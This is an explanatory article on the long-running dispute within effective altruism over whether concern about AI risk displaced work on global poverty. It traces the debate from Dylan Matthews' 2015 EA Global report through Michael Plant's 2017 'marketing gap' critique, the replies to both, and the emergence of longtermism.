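# The dispute over whether AI risk would crowd out global poverty in effective altruism

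## Effective altruism and its causes before August 2015

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. It became known for directing donations to cheap, well-tested aid for the world's poorest people, such as insecticide-treated nets against malaria. Some members also worked on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe. In August 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews reported from a movement conference that this concern was displacing the work on poverty. The dispute that followed has lasted more than a decade and covers two questions that are easy to confuse: what the movement should fund and what it did fund.

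In effective altruism, a "cause area" or "cause" is a broad problem that donors and workers can choose to address, such as global poverty, animal welfare or AI risk.

### From the drowning child to Giving What We Can

The poverty work goes back to "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", an essay that the philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. Giving What We Can reprints it as *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. The weaker form of Singer's main premise is that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do so. By this premise, someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. The premise makes no exception for distance or for how many other people could help, so a child ten thousand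 miles away has the same claim as one ten yards away, provided that help can reach both. Singer rejected the argument that nobody owes more than £5 because £5 from everybody would be enough for the refugees. He answered that this follows only if everybody does give £5, which they don't.

Singer argued that comfortable people should give, but his argument left open which charities should get the money. Aid researchers had begun to answer that question. Ord and MacAskill (2016), two Oxford philosophers who helped found effective altruism, told this history in the opening talk of EA Global, the movement's main conference. Toby Ord gave the example of malaria nets. People working in aid had long argued, without testing it, over whether families would value a net more if they paid a little for it. Researchers eventually ran the tests and found that giving nets away worked better. Holden Karnofsky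 and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to bring this kind of evidence to individual donors, and published its first recommendations in 2008. They looked at schooling for disadvantaged children in New York as well as poverty abroad, and came to concentrate on poverty abroad.

Ord came to the same question through philosophy. In 2005, as a student, he wrote an examination essay on whether people must forgo a luxury whenever the money could save a life. He read Singer for the essay and resolved to give away most of what he would earn. In November 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. It had 23 founding members and a year later, by its own count, had 64, who had pledged $21 million in total.

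In 2011, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd added 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the two organisations needed a common legal body. Seventeen people voted on its name and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) dates the term to that vote, on 3 December 2011. Ord recalled that they had not been sure anyone would use the name much.

### The circles that worried about extinction

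Other people had come to reason in similar ways because they worried about "existential risk", a term coined by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), Ord defined it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a collapse from which civilisation never recovered or a permanent totalitarian state would also count. Ord groups them together because humanity could not recover from even one such event, and so cannot learn to prevent them by trial and error.

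The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then named the Singularity Institute, studied the safety of artificial intelligence in California's Bay Area. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking whose readers often shared the institute's fears. The EA Forum wiki's *history of effective altruism* traces this "rationality community" to the early 2000s. According to doc.surf's *effective altruism*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the movement, these groups began to converge with the charity evaluators and people pledging to donate in the second half of that decade, before anyone had voted on a name for the movement.

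Accounts of the movement's origins differ. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* describes a movement that began with a humanist concern for the global poor and later drifted towards AI and the far future. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that there was no drift, because from the beginning the movement spoke about global poverty to the public and new recruits, and about AI and existential risk to its core members.

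The public record fits the first account well. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-based society reaches $250m in charity pledges* describes Giving What We Can as a society "aimed at ending global poverty". MacAskill conceded that the vast majority of media coverage and academic criticism had dealt with the movement's work on poverty, but he called it a misconception that effective altruism is only about poverty.

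Yet the evidence for an early interest in extinction is just as solid. *Giving What We Can*, an official University of Oxford case study of the group's impact, describes the group as dedicated to fighting poverty. It also records that Ord had been a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute since 2006, three years before the launch, and that the institute was among the bodies that gave the group administrative help and hosted its events. When Ord and MacAskill first met, in an Oxford graveyard in the spring of 2009, they talked for five hours. Ord raised topics from all three of the movement's later main causes: intestinal worms, the harm that different foods do to animals, and existential risk.

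MacAskill's reaction is evidence against the stronger part of Gleiberman's thesis. He had spent the previous summer raising money for the aid charity Care International and thought Ord was "literally insane" on the subject of existential risk, so poverty was not a cover story for him in 2009. Ord had pledged most of his lifetime earnings before there was a movement to recruit anyone into, which looks more like sincere interest in both causes than using one as a front. These are the founders' own recollections, told on stage seven years later, and they don't establish what other early members intended. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Focusing on helping the worst-off instead of empowering the best*, took a middle position. One described a conversation between two worldviews from the start. Another agreed, but remembered that the public brand was poverty charities and "earning to give"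 (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), and thought the later change of emphasis was a deliberate pivot. A newcomer could therefore have joined a poverty movement in good faith while some of its founders had wider plans.

### How members compare causes

Effective altruists rank causes by three criteria, which Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, give as importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance, or scale, is the size of the problem. Tractability is how far more work would reduce it, and neglectedness is how little others already spend on it. Multiplied together, they give the value of an extra dollar:

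good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor often outweighs the others. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on one problem and $10 million on another. A further $1 million would raise spending on the first by 0.1% and on the second by 10%, a hundredfold difference. If the two problems were equally tractable, the money would do more good on the second even if that problem were only one-fiftieth as important.

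The calculation is about what the next dollar would achieve, not what the average dollar achieves or which problem is biggest. Taillandier and colleagues describe how Max Dalton, later the director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, applied it to research on tropical diseases in 2015. He estimated what one more dollar would add to a research programme, whereas an average would have credited that dollar with the results of all the earlier ones. Ord made the same point about people's work. He thought the existential risk from engineered diseases was perhaps a half or a quarter of that from AI, but that a person who was several times better at biosecurity than at AI work should still choose biosecurity.

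This method makes causes compete for money. A dollar spent on AI research can't also buy malaria nets, and because all problems are ranked together, a new argument for AI research can lower the rank of nets even though they work as well as before. The competition eases as funding grows, because each grant makes a cause a little less neglected and the best use of the next dollar may then be elsewhere.

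When results are uncertain, effective altruists compare expected values, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A grant with a 1 in 100 chance of saving 5,000 lives and a 99 in 100 chance of achieving nothing has an expected value of 50 lives, so it ranks above a grant that is certain to save 10. For work to prevent human extinction, the stakes are far larger and the probabilities much harder to know. MacAskill grants that no randomised trial can measure the chance of human extinction over the next two centuries, but he considers careful argument and theoretical models to also be part of the scientific method, broadly understood.

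One effective altruist whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed still gave mostly to charities fighting malaria and parasitic worms. This person accepted that malaria work did not have the highest expected value, but considered the very large values in longtermist calculations "kind of like magic numbers". Estimates for poverty charities can also be badly wrong. In 2012 Giving What We Can revised its estimate of the cost-effectiveness of deworming after significant errors were found in the underlying study. But other researchers could find those errors by checking the data, and there is no comparable data on how often advanced AI destroys a civilisation.

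The effective altruism movement is open in principle to any cause, a position it calls cause neutrality. MacAskill derives it from two assumptions, that people should do as much good as possible with the resources they have set aside for the purpose, and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. Anyone who accepts both has a reason to switch from one problem to another if they could do more good that way. GiveWell can still work only on poverty, and a donor can compare all the causes and choose malaria, but no cause is guaranteed a share of the movement's resources. A critic who accepts cause neutrality therefore cannot object merely that poverty received a smaller share, and has to argue that the case for AI work is mistaken or that the movement misled the people who joined it.

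It is unclear how many donors understood those terms in the early years. MacAskill led the drafting of the Centre's definition and aimed in part to match what the movement's leaders already believed, so the definition is weak evidence of what an ordinary member thought in 2012. But the idea was public by 2013, when Karnofsky wrote of doing "as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour" without naming a cause.

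Later writers sort the causes into "longtermist" and "near-termist", terms that came into use only after 2015. MacAskill explained longtermism to 80,000 Hours as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The word appears, still with a hyphen, in Wiblin's (2017) interview with Ord, *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*. "Near-termist" describes people or causes focused on those alive now or soon, such as the global poor and farmed animals. The terms fit AI risk imperfectly, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are already alive.

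### Three tests of crowding out

Crowding out means that one cause gets less money, labour, attention or standing than it would have had if another cause had not grown. Nobody can observe what global poverty would have received in that case. Poverty's share of the movement's resources and the number of dollars or workers it receives are simpler to measure, but neither alone shows crowding out.

The three standards can give very different results. In an invented example, a movement's yearly budget grows from 100 to 400, and its spending on poverty grows from 90 to 200. Poverty's share has fallen from 90% to 50%, which looks like displacement, but the amount spent on it has more than doubled, which could be seen as success. If poverty had kept its old share, it would now receive 360, so by that standard it has lost 160.

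But the counterfactual of 360 assumes that the budget would have reached 400 without AI, and AI may have attracted money that would not otherwise have come. If the other causes still receive the 10 they began with and AI accounts for the remaining 190, the loss to poverty depends on what the AI donors would have done instead.

| Without AI as a cause | Poverty would have received | Effect of AI on poverty |
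|---|---|---|
| The budget still reaches 400 and poverty keeps its 90% | 360 | loses 160 |
| Half of the AI money goes to poverty, and the rest never comes | 295 | loses 95 |
| None of the AI money comes | 200 | no change |
| None of the AI money comes, nor does 20 that people drawn in by AI gave to poverty | 180 | gains 20 |

The figure could also lie above 360, if talk of AI had discouraged donors who would otherwise have given to poverty. Accounts showing 90, then 200, are consistent with every row. To choose between the rows, one has to know whether the donors gave to poverty before they gave to AI, what they said they would otherwise do with the money, and whether a single funder was dividing a fixed sum.

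A budget can grow when a new cause brings in new donors, but attention is more limited. A conference has only so many hours on its main stage, so time spent on AI leaves less time for global poverty.

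## Dylan Matthews' 2015 report from EA Global and the replies

EA Global took place at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015, with separate sessions in Oxford and Melbourne. Matthews called the California panel on AI risk the "most hyped event" of the conference, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). The panel's speakers included Tesla and SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Nate Soares of MIRI and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

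Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalled that most of the effective altruists he had met before EA Global were earning to give to global health charities. He knew some of them worried about AI, but still thought of the movement as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people". Most of his conversations that weekend were about AI.

He published his account as Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews praised the movement's work on charity evaluation and factory farming, but wrote that a cause once "mostly about fighting global poverty" was turning into a way to fund computer science research. The article combined several claims that need different evidence:

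- AI dominated the conference and was taking over the movement.
- Some attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" beside AI risk.
- The case for AI work multiplied tiny, invented probabilities by enormous numbers of future people.
- The members' backgrounds biased them towards it.
- Spending on the movement's own growth could become self-serving.

### Was AI taking over?

Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to AI safety work, replied in *Figure/Ground Illusions* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that AI seemed dominant in effective altruism only because people outside the movement ignored it. He cited a survey of 813 effective altruists, of whom 77 had donated to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Among ten areas of concern, global poverty ranked first, AI risk fifth, other existential risks seventh and the rest of the far future last. Alexander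 thought even these figures exaggerated the interest in AI, because the AI sites had publicised the survey the most.

He had not attended the conference, but he counted about thirty events in the programme, one explicitly about AI and two about existential risk more generally. He suspected that the AI panel got special billing because Musk was on it. But a count of sessions gives a talk in a side room the same weight as the main panel, so it can't refute Matthews' account of what was prominent or what people talked about between sessions. One reporter's conversations in the Bay Area, where MIRI is based, are also weak evidence about members elsewhere.

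Alexander also compared budgets, estimating that the world gave about $50 billion a year to global poverty and less than $5 million to AI risk. A person who urged donors to choose AI was therefore asking for more than one ten-thousandth of the combined total. His AI figure may have been low. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gives budgets of about $1 million a year each for MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and also lists a $10 million donation from Musk for research grants. If researchers had spent all of Musk's money in one year, the total would have been about $12 million, or roughly 1/4,000 of the poverty budget. That is still very little, but Matthews was worried about how one movement used its own resources, which the world's aid spending does not measure. A commenter, Carl Shulman, made a more relevant comparison when he noted that Open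 Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, had put $1 million into the same AI grants programme as Musk and had just given $25 million to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in East Africa.

Another commenter, Jiro, pointed out that all these numbers measured AI's share at a single time, whereas "taking over" implies that the share is growing. Jiro wrote that if a quarter of doctors believed in homeopathy, many people would say it was taking over medicine, even though a quarter is far from a majority. Alexander answered that he would bet that AI's share had fallen since 2010, when LessWrong readers made up much of the movement, but he admitted that one year of survey data could not show a trend. Shulman listed some changes that favoured Matthews' view, including Open Philanthropy's new interest in AI and perhaps more AI-minded people at events. A third commenter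 warned that estimating a rate of change from noisy impressions amplifies the noise. Neither Matthews nor Alexander had the data to settle this in August 2015, but later surveys supplied it.

AI's share of the movement's donations could have risen without poverty charities losing money. In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism*, Jeff Kaufman (2015) argued that most people who gave to AI work through the movement would otherwise have spent the money on themselves. He conceded that some had switched from Oxfam to MIRI, but believed that far more people had joined the movement and greatly increased their giving to poverty charities. He thought the AI advocates were wrong about priorities, so he had no reason to favor them, but he offered no figures.

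### Bostrom's sum and the wizard

The "rounding error" remark came from an argument about future people. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, Matthews explained that about 108 billion people had lived so far, and that the total will reach 3 quadrillion if humanity lasts another 50 million years at current trends. Everyone who had lived by 2015 would then make up 0.0036% of all humans.

Bostrom's estimate is much larger. If humanity settles other solar systems and learns to run human minds on computers, he calculates, there could be 10⁵² future lives of 100 years each (a 1 followed by 52 zeros). He allows only a 1% chance that this is right, and then considers an action that lowers existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. That is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. The expected value is therefore:

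10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom describes the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰. His own inputs give a number ten billion times larger. In his paraphrase, Matthews wrote the risk reduction as 10⁻¹⁷ percent, ten times Bostrom's figure. He also wrote that it would save "100 billion more lives" than preventing the genocide of a billion people, which turns the multiplication into an addition and gives a total of only 101 billion lives.

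| Version | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's inputs, multiplied out | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| The result as Bostrom states it | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Matthews' paraphrase | 10⁻¹⁹ | about 10¹¹ |

None of these slips changes the ranking of causes, because even the smallest total exceeds the number of people alive. But if an error of a factor of ten billion doesn't change the conclusion, then evidence about the inputs hardly matters either, which was close to Matthews' complaint. Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate that leaves out space settlement and digital minds. It assumes 10¹⁶ lives and a risk reduction of 10⁻⁸, which Bostrom correctly multiplies to get 10⁸ expected lives. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes this version in a later critique, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, and argues that estimates of this kind still inflate the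 value of reducing existential risk.

Matthews objected that the probabilities were "literally just made up". A $1,000 donation to MIRI might cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ and save an expected 10³⁵ lives, or it might cut the risk by a number with dozens more zeros after the decimal point and save effectively nobody. He doubted that anyone could tell which.

Matthews then gave an example, which Ball (2021) reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*. A wizard says humanity will go extinct unless you pay $10 for a magic spell. If you give the wizard even a 10⁻¹⁷ percent chance of being right, the expected benefit is 10³² lives by Matthews' count (strictly 10³³), so you ought to pay. This is a case of Pascal's mugging, the puzzle that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can outweigh everything else in an expected value calculation. Matthews took the term from Bostrom, but it came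 from MIRI, where Eliezer Yudkowsky had posed the puzzle as an unsolved problem, not as advice.

### How small were the probabilities?

In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Alexander attacked the smaller of Matthews' two numbers, which he counted as 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined that just as a researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI, a tornado lifts the researcher into the air, a meteorite strikes, and terrorists blow up the building below. A newspaper reports a tied election between Trump and Sanders, and the researcher has just won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the chance Matthews had thought it reasonable to give an AI charity. He argued that people who invent a probability still have to check that it is believable.

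That shows that 10⁻⁶⁶ is absurd, but not that 10⁻¹⁷ is, and a chance of 10⁻¹⁷ favours AI charities only if one multiplies it by something like 10⁵² lives. Alexander was therefore defending an argument that he said the AI risk movement neither relied on nor used often.

Ryan Carey, another effective altruist, replied that the probabilities were not tiny. Matthews had doubted whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, and whether AI might remain a mere tool. Carey answered that the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050, and that a sufficiently powerful tool would let one person dominate everyone else. He argued that real uncertainty about such questions should put estimates nearer to 50% than to 10⁻¹⁵. He also quoted Robert Wiblin's comparison with election campaign volunteers, whose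 efforts nobody calls a Pascal's mugging even though each one's chance of swinging a US presidential election is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) likewise describes the danger as "high-probability if we do nothing to avert it". MIRI did not want donations "just in case", and would have moved to other projects if it had thought the risk very unlikely. MIRI also clarified Bostrom's remark on the panel that people had a "low" probability of making a difference, from which Matthews and others apparently concluded that he considered the whole cause speculative. Bostrom told MIRI he had meant that any one audience member was very unlikely to save the world from an AI catastrophe, not that a catastrophe was very unlikely.

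Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the chance that the whole effort succeeds with the chance that one more donation decides the outcome. Yudkowsky had distinguished the two in 2013. In any large project that either succeeds or fails, whether electing a president or making AI safe, each extra dollar raises the probability of success only slightly. The reasoning becomes Pascalian only when the whole project has a tiny chance of success and someone uses the huge payoff to shut down discussion. MIRI and Carey had the better argument on this point. But Matthews was reporting an argument that he said was the common response of people at the conference, and MIRI's rejection of it does not mean that the attendees rejected it.

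Matthews also objected that the argument counted unborn people equally with the living. Carey replied that the argument holds even if future people count for much less. If each of the next dozen generations matters only 10% as much as ours, together they matter 1.2 times as much. This reply works against someone who discounts future people, but not against someone who thinks creating additional people has no moral value.

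### The "rounding error" and the big tent

*Effective altruism is a big tent*, by Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, rejected the "rounding error" language. They wrote that dismissing the suffering of the poor was "not defensible". They said that people focused on AI were a minority, and that Giving What We Can, GiveWell, The Life You Can Save and Charity Science all still concentrated on poor countries. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year for Google towards education, development and renewable energy, had given a featured talk just before the AI panel. Hutchinson and her colleague added that even people who care mostly about the long term have reason to reduce poverty, because healthier and better-educated people make societies richer and less prone to conflict.

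This was a promise of courtesy and room for everyone, but it did not settle how the causes ranked. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's calculation and chooses causes by expected value alone is committed to something like the "rounding error" view. The long-term benefits of poverty work could change that only if they were also astronomically large.

A commenter on the EA Forum wrote that global poverty "genuinely is increasingly marginalised", and that its prominence in public was often a device to recruit people who could then be steered towards existential risk or movement building. Gleiberman later made a similar accusation at length. The commenter favoured poverty charities and had not attended the conference. They declined to name the organisations involved, so nobody could check the claim, but they did cite another member, Sasha Cooper, who had noticed that people committed to poverty work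 were often regarded as "incomplete or fledgling EAs".

### Bias and self-expansion

Matthews wrote that the movement was very white, very male and full of tech workers, and that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science would save the world. Carey replied that critics would call AI safety advocates uninformed if they weren't computer scientists and self-serving if they were. The advocates were in fact a mixture. Bostrom had started out as a philosopher, Russell had come to the problem after a career in AI, and Yudkowsky had originally wanted to build AI but had to turn to making it safe. Alexander pointed out that critics could use the same objection against animal welfare, a cause Matthews championed.

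People's backgrounds can explain why they find an argument attractive, but do not determine whether it is sound. Still, people with similar training may overlook the same mistakes, which is a reason to seek outside criticism. The Centre's staff agreed that the movement should become more diverse and admitted there was some truth in Matthews' charge that the movement was self-congratulatory.

Matthews' warning about "meta-charity", or giving to organisations that promote effective giving, met even less resistance. He wrote that, taken too far, it produces a movement "really good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at actually helping people". Kaufman had told the same conference that a movement could not focus only on growth and expect to switch to helping people later. He tried to split his own efforts equally between the two.

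### Kaufman's case for poverty

Kaufman made that remark in *Why Global Poverty?* (Kaufman, 2015), a talk on why effective altruists should prioritise global poverty. He wrote it in two hours because he had been expecting to sit on a panel. He began with what rich countries spend to protect health. Britain's National Health Service would spend up to about $50,000 for an extra year of healthy life, and the US Environmental Protection Agency would require power plants to spend up to $9.1 million to prevent one death. By GiveWell's very rough estimates, nets saved a life for about $2,300 and deworming provided an extra year of healthy life for about $75. On those figures, a dollar spent on nets did nearly 4,000 times as much good as a dollar spent at the EPA's limit.

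But poverty had to beat every other cause too, so Kaufman went through the main rivals. Some existential risks, such as asteroids, are well understood, so governments already fund work on them. AI risk was neglected, which counted in its favour, but he did not see how anyone working on it could tell whether they were making progress. People succeed, he argued, when they have good feedback loops. A shopper who buys a bad product can complain or go elsewhere. The recipients of charity usually can't, so donors must consult them, give them cash or run experiments. An AI researcher can prove a theorem and win mathematicians' respect, and if it was the wrong theorem to work on, "everything will still seem like it's going well".

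Animal welfare work had feedback, but Kaufman valued humans much more than animals. He added, as a weaker consideration, that a healthy child will go on to earn and help others. He supported movement growth only alongside direct help. He therefore considered GiveWell's top charities the best way to help people now, though he allowed that the answer could change.

A critic on LessWrong and the EA Forum replied that people can have good reason to expect an effect they will never observe. The founders of the Against Malaria Foundation had to choose nets before they had seen their own programme work. The critic also imagined a driver on an empty road who meets a man with a flat tyre and then notices someone lying motionless further on. The driver knows how to change a tyre and has no medical training, but would not choose the tyre for that reason. The critic is right that a lack of feedback does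 not make a cause worthless. But the foundation could later find out whether its nets worked, and the driver can see the person on the road, whereas in 2015 people disagreed about whether the danger from AI was real.

Kaufman's figures show how much that dispute matters, even if only living people count. Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion of research had a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill 7 billion people, and that every dollar contributed equally. A donation of $1,000 would then save an expected 70 lives, against about 0.4 if spent on nets. The two would be equal if the research had a 1 in 16,000 chance of success. The answer depends on a probability that no experiment could measure, even though Pascal's mugging plays no part here. Slate Star Codex later quoted a critic who put the chance of human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less".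 On that estimate, nets would do at least sixty times as much good. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a later EA Forum post, points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks. But a precaution can be worth its price without being the best use of the next dollar.

### Matthews changes his mind

Matthews remained sympathetic to the movement. In 2022 he wrote that finding it had transformed his outlook and inspired him to help found Future Perfect, a section of Vox. He was still worried about its drift towards longtermism and politics and its dependence on a few very rich donors.

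In April 2026 Matthews went much further and retracted his dismissal of AI's importance, writing that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". At the 2015 conference he had met Chris Olah, who went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who now shapes the character of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. Unlike him, they had been open to the possibility that AI would transform society. Matthews blamed his error on his trust in mainstream institutions, which had shown no alarm, and his distaste for anything that sounded like futurism. He now gives far more weight to the forecasts of people who worried about AI early, though he still thinks 30% annual economic growth is not the most likely outcome.

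Matthews did not say whether global poverty had lost money, workers or standing to AI, the fear that had prompted his article. He also did not withdraw his objection to Pascal's mugging. Even if he was wrong about AI, he could have been right about displacement, since a movement can neglect one important problem to work on another. He now works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and disclosed this in the post. His employer's interest in AI safety is a reason to read his praise of the field with some care, but readers can check AI's progress since 2015 without relying on his opinion.

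On the EA Forum, several readers disputed the lesson he drew. One long-standing sceptic of AI safety work argued that predicting AI's rise is not the same as making it safer. The sceptic could not name a breakthrough by MIRI or Redwood, and suspected that AI companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, for commercial reasons. The sceptic also thought the movement might have done more good, and kept more of its momentum, if it had stuck to malaria nets and hen welfare. Others answered that nets are worth much less if AI kills everyone within a few years, because estimates of their value assume that the children they save will live full lives. Another reader suggested that early safety advocates might have made things worse by helping to start the race to build advanced AI.

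One commenter argued that the attention to AI that alarmed Matthews in 2015 could end up bringing more money to poverty work than it took away, if a substantial part of the Anthropic co-founders' giving goes to global health. The co-founders, many of whose early colleagues came from the movement, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the commenter valued at about $37.8 billion.

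## The 2017 dispute over what newcomers were told, and how members' priorities moved

Matthews wrote as a visitor about what he heard at one conference. In July 2017 Michael Plant, a philosopher and member of the movement, raised a related complaint about what it told the public. He argued in *The marketing gap and a plea for moral inclusivity* that effective altruism presented itself as a way to fight poverty, while many committed members thought other causes mattered more, especially the far future and AI, and put their own time and money into those.

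### The marketing gap

Plant saw two possible explanations. The movement had grown out of Singer's essay on famine, so its publicity might have lagged behind members who had since changed their minds. Or members might have decided that poverty was easier to sell than "comparatively weird stuff like AI and animal suffering", and kept those causes for later.

Plant expected harm either way. He imagined someone who joins because an outreach officer talked about poverty, becomes heavily involved, and then discovers that the officer believed in something else. The recruit would distrust the officer and perhaps other members. He thought even a false impression of this kind would damage a movement that depended on a reputation for integrity.

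His remedy was "moral inclusivity", meaning that organisations that introduce people to the movement should set out the most important problems according to several moral outlooks, without endorsing any. A speaker could still begin with the drowning child thought experiment and the difference between good and bad charities, then explain that some members help people alive today, some help animals and some try to prevent human extinction. He thought specialised bodies such as the Future of Humanity Institute needn't change, since people could already tell from their names what they worked on.

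Plant argued that even members who were certain of their own moral theory should want a broader movement. If a movement becomes known for one view, people who dislike it leave, usually without saying anything, and the rest lose their most useful critics. People who hope for jobs in the movement drift towards the opinions that employers seem to reward. A broader movement would also attract more people, who could cooperate despite their differences. And members could spend their time on the world's problems instead of fighting over the one approved view, as churches that split over gay marriage had fought.

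### Do future people count?

Plant singled out 80,000 Hours, whose list of priorities he thought made sense only on the total view, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, added up over everyone who ever lives. Creating a happy person therefore does good, and extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents all the lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, doing good means making existing people better off, and never being born harms nobody. Extinction is still bad for the people it kills, but the absence of future generations is not a further loss.

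Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that AI ranks high on either view. He supposed at least a 10% chance of advanced AI within the lifetimes of people now alive, and a 10% chance of disaster if it came. With 7.5 billion people in the world, that gives:

0.10 × 0.10 × 7.5 billion = 75 million expected deaths

Todd converted this to one or two million deaths a year. On his organisation's scale of problem size, AI would drop from 15 points to 12 but stay among the top causes. On the total view, if the disaster also prevented the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's cautious estimate, the same 1% chance would mean an expected loss of 10¹⁴ lives, more than a million times as many.

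So a person can care only about people alive today and still worry a great deal about AI. But the result depends on two guessed probabilities, and someone who put each at 1 in 1,000 would get 7,500 expected deaths. The calculation also estimates the size of the danger without estimating how much a donation would reduce it, which was Kaufman's doubt in 2015.

Plant himself was inclined to combine a person-affecting view with the Epicurean view that death is not bad for the person who dies. A disaster that suddenly killed everyone would then matter only because of a few moments of suffering, while the 500 million people with anxiety or depression would matter enormously. Todd couldn't think of anyone else who explicitly held both views, and argued that even Plant should care about pandemics because of the suffering they cause. He put the burden of mental illness at 150 million healthy years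 lost annually, and that of a possible repeat of the 1918 influenza at 2.5 million. Todd called this a factor of 300, though his figures give 60. Plant answered that influenza lasts about two weeks and depression can last all year, which would widen the gap by another factor of 26. Todd's remaining argument was that pandemics were more neglected, since the world spent $1 billion to $10 billion a year on them and well over $10 billion on antidepressants alone.

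Todd also argued from moral uncertainty that someone who gives the total view and a person-affecting view even odds of being correct should still place significant value on the far future, because halving a number like 10¹⁴ hardly matters. Plant doubted that this was the right way to handle uncertainty between moral theories. He added that if 80,000 Hours' ranking of causes depended mostly on this argument, it should tell its readers so, because very few people had heard of the argument.

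They also disagreed about what ordinary people believe. Todd reported that over 90% of people in informal workshop polls valued future generations. Plant suspected they had been asked whether to prevent one person's suffering next year or a hundred people's suffering in a century. Someone with a person-affecting view could choose the hundred if those people were already alive. He doubted that many philosophy students would rather create 200 happy people than relieve the suffering of 100 living people. That question separates the two views, but Plant hadn't polled anyone on it.

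### Had anyone misled the newcomers?

Todd agreed that people who advertised poverty work while supporting other causes were "a big problem". But he said 80,000 Hours had stopped doing this in 2014, when it published its own view of the causes, and that it offered a quiz that reranked them by the reader's values. Plant added a correction to his post on 10 July, though he still didn't think a quiz attached to a preferred list made an organisation morally inclusive.

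Giving What We Can replied that it was updating its website to reflect its openness to all causes. Its blog would keep featuring poverty while most of its members cared mainly about global health, but its top recommendation to donors was now a set of funds covering four cause areas. Plant thought the two organisations' positions would confuse people, since one focused on poverty because its members did, while the other encouraged its readers to prioritise the far future. Todd answered that neither claimed to speak for the whole movement. The movement's general website mentioned several causes without ranking them, although most of its introduction was about poverty.

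One commenter pointed out that poverty had been the most popular cause in the 2014, 2015 and 2017 surveys of effective altruists. The publicity might therefore have described the membership fairly, even if the leaders thought differently. The other causes together had more supporters than poverty, however, and a newcomer who came for poverty would find plenty of like-minded members but could still discover that the people running the organisations had other priorities.

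Several people doubted the remedy would work. One argued that listeners remember the examples in a talk far better than a disclaimer at the end, so a talk about malaria nets leaves the impression that the movement is about malaria nets. Another commenter asked whether newcomers noticed the gap, or whether it mainly troubled experienced members who felt guilty about it. Nobody produced evidence on this. A third thought outreach should use whatever would attract "the masses". Plant replied that he expected this thinking to "blow up in our faces", because people resent being manipulated.

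### Two camps get their names

Plant wrote of "the far future" because the camps didn't yet have settled names. The usual phrase was something like "people interested in x-risk reduction" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In *'Longtermism'* (2019), MacAskill recalled that Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith began looking for a better term while Ord was writing a book on the subject. MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017, though the hyphenated form in that year's interview with Ord may be older.

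MacAskill first defined longtermism as the view that an action's effect on the very long-run future is the most important determinant of its value. By 2019 he preferred to call that "strong longtermism" and to use "longtermism" for a milder view, that the long-run future deserves particular concern. He expected the milder view to win more support, and compared it to environmentalism, which holds that the environment is important but not always the most important thing. People who call themselves longtermists may therefore mean either view, and only the strong one implies that poverty work must come second unless it also does the most for the distant future.

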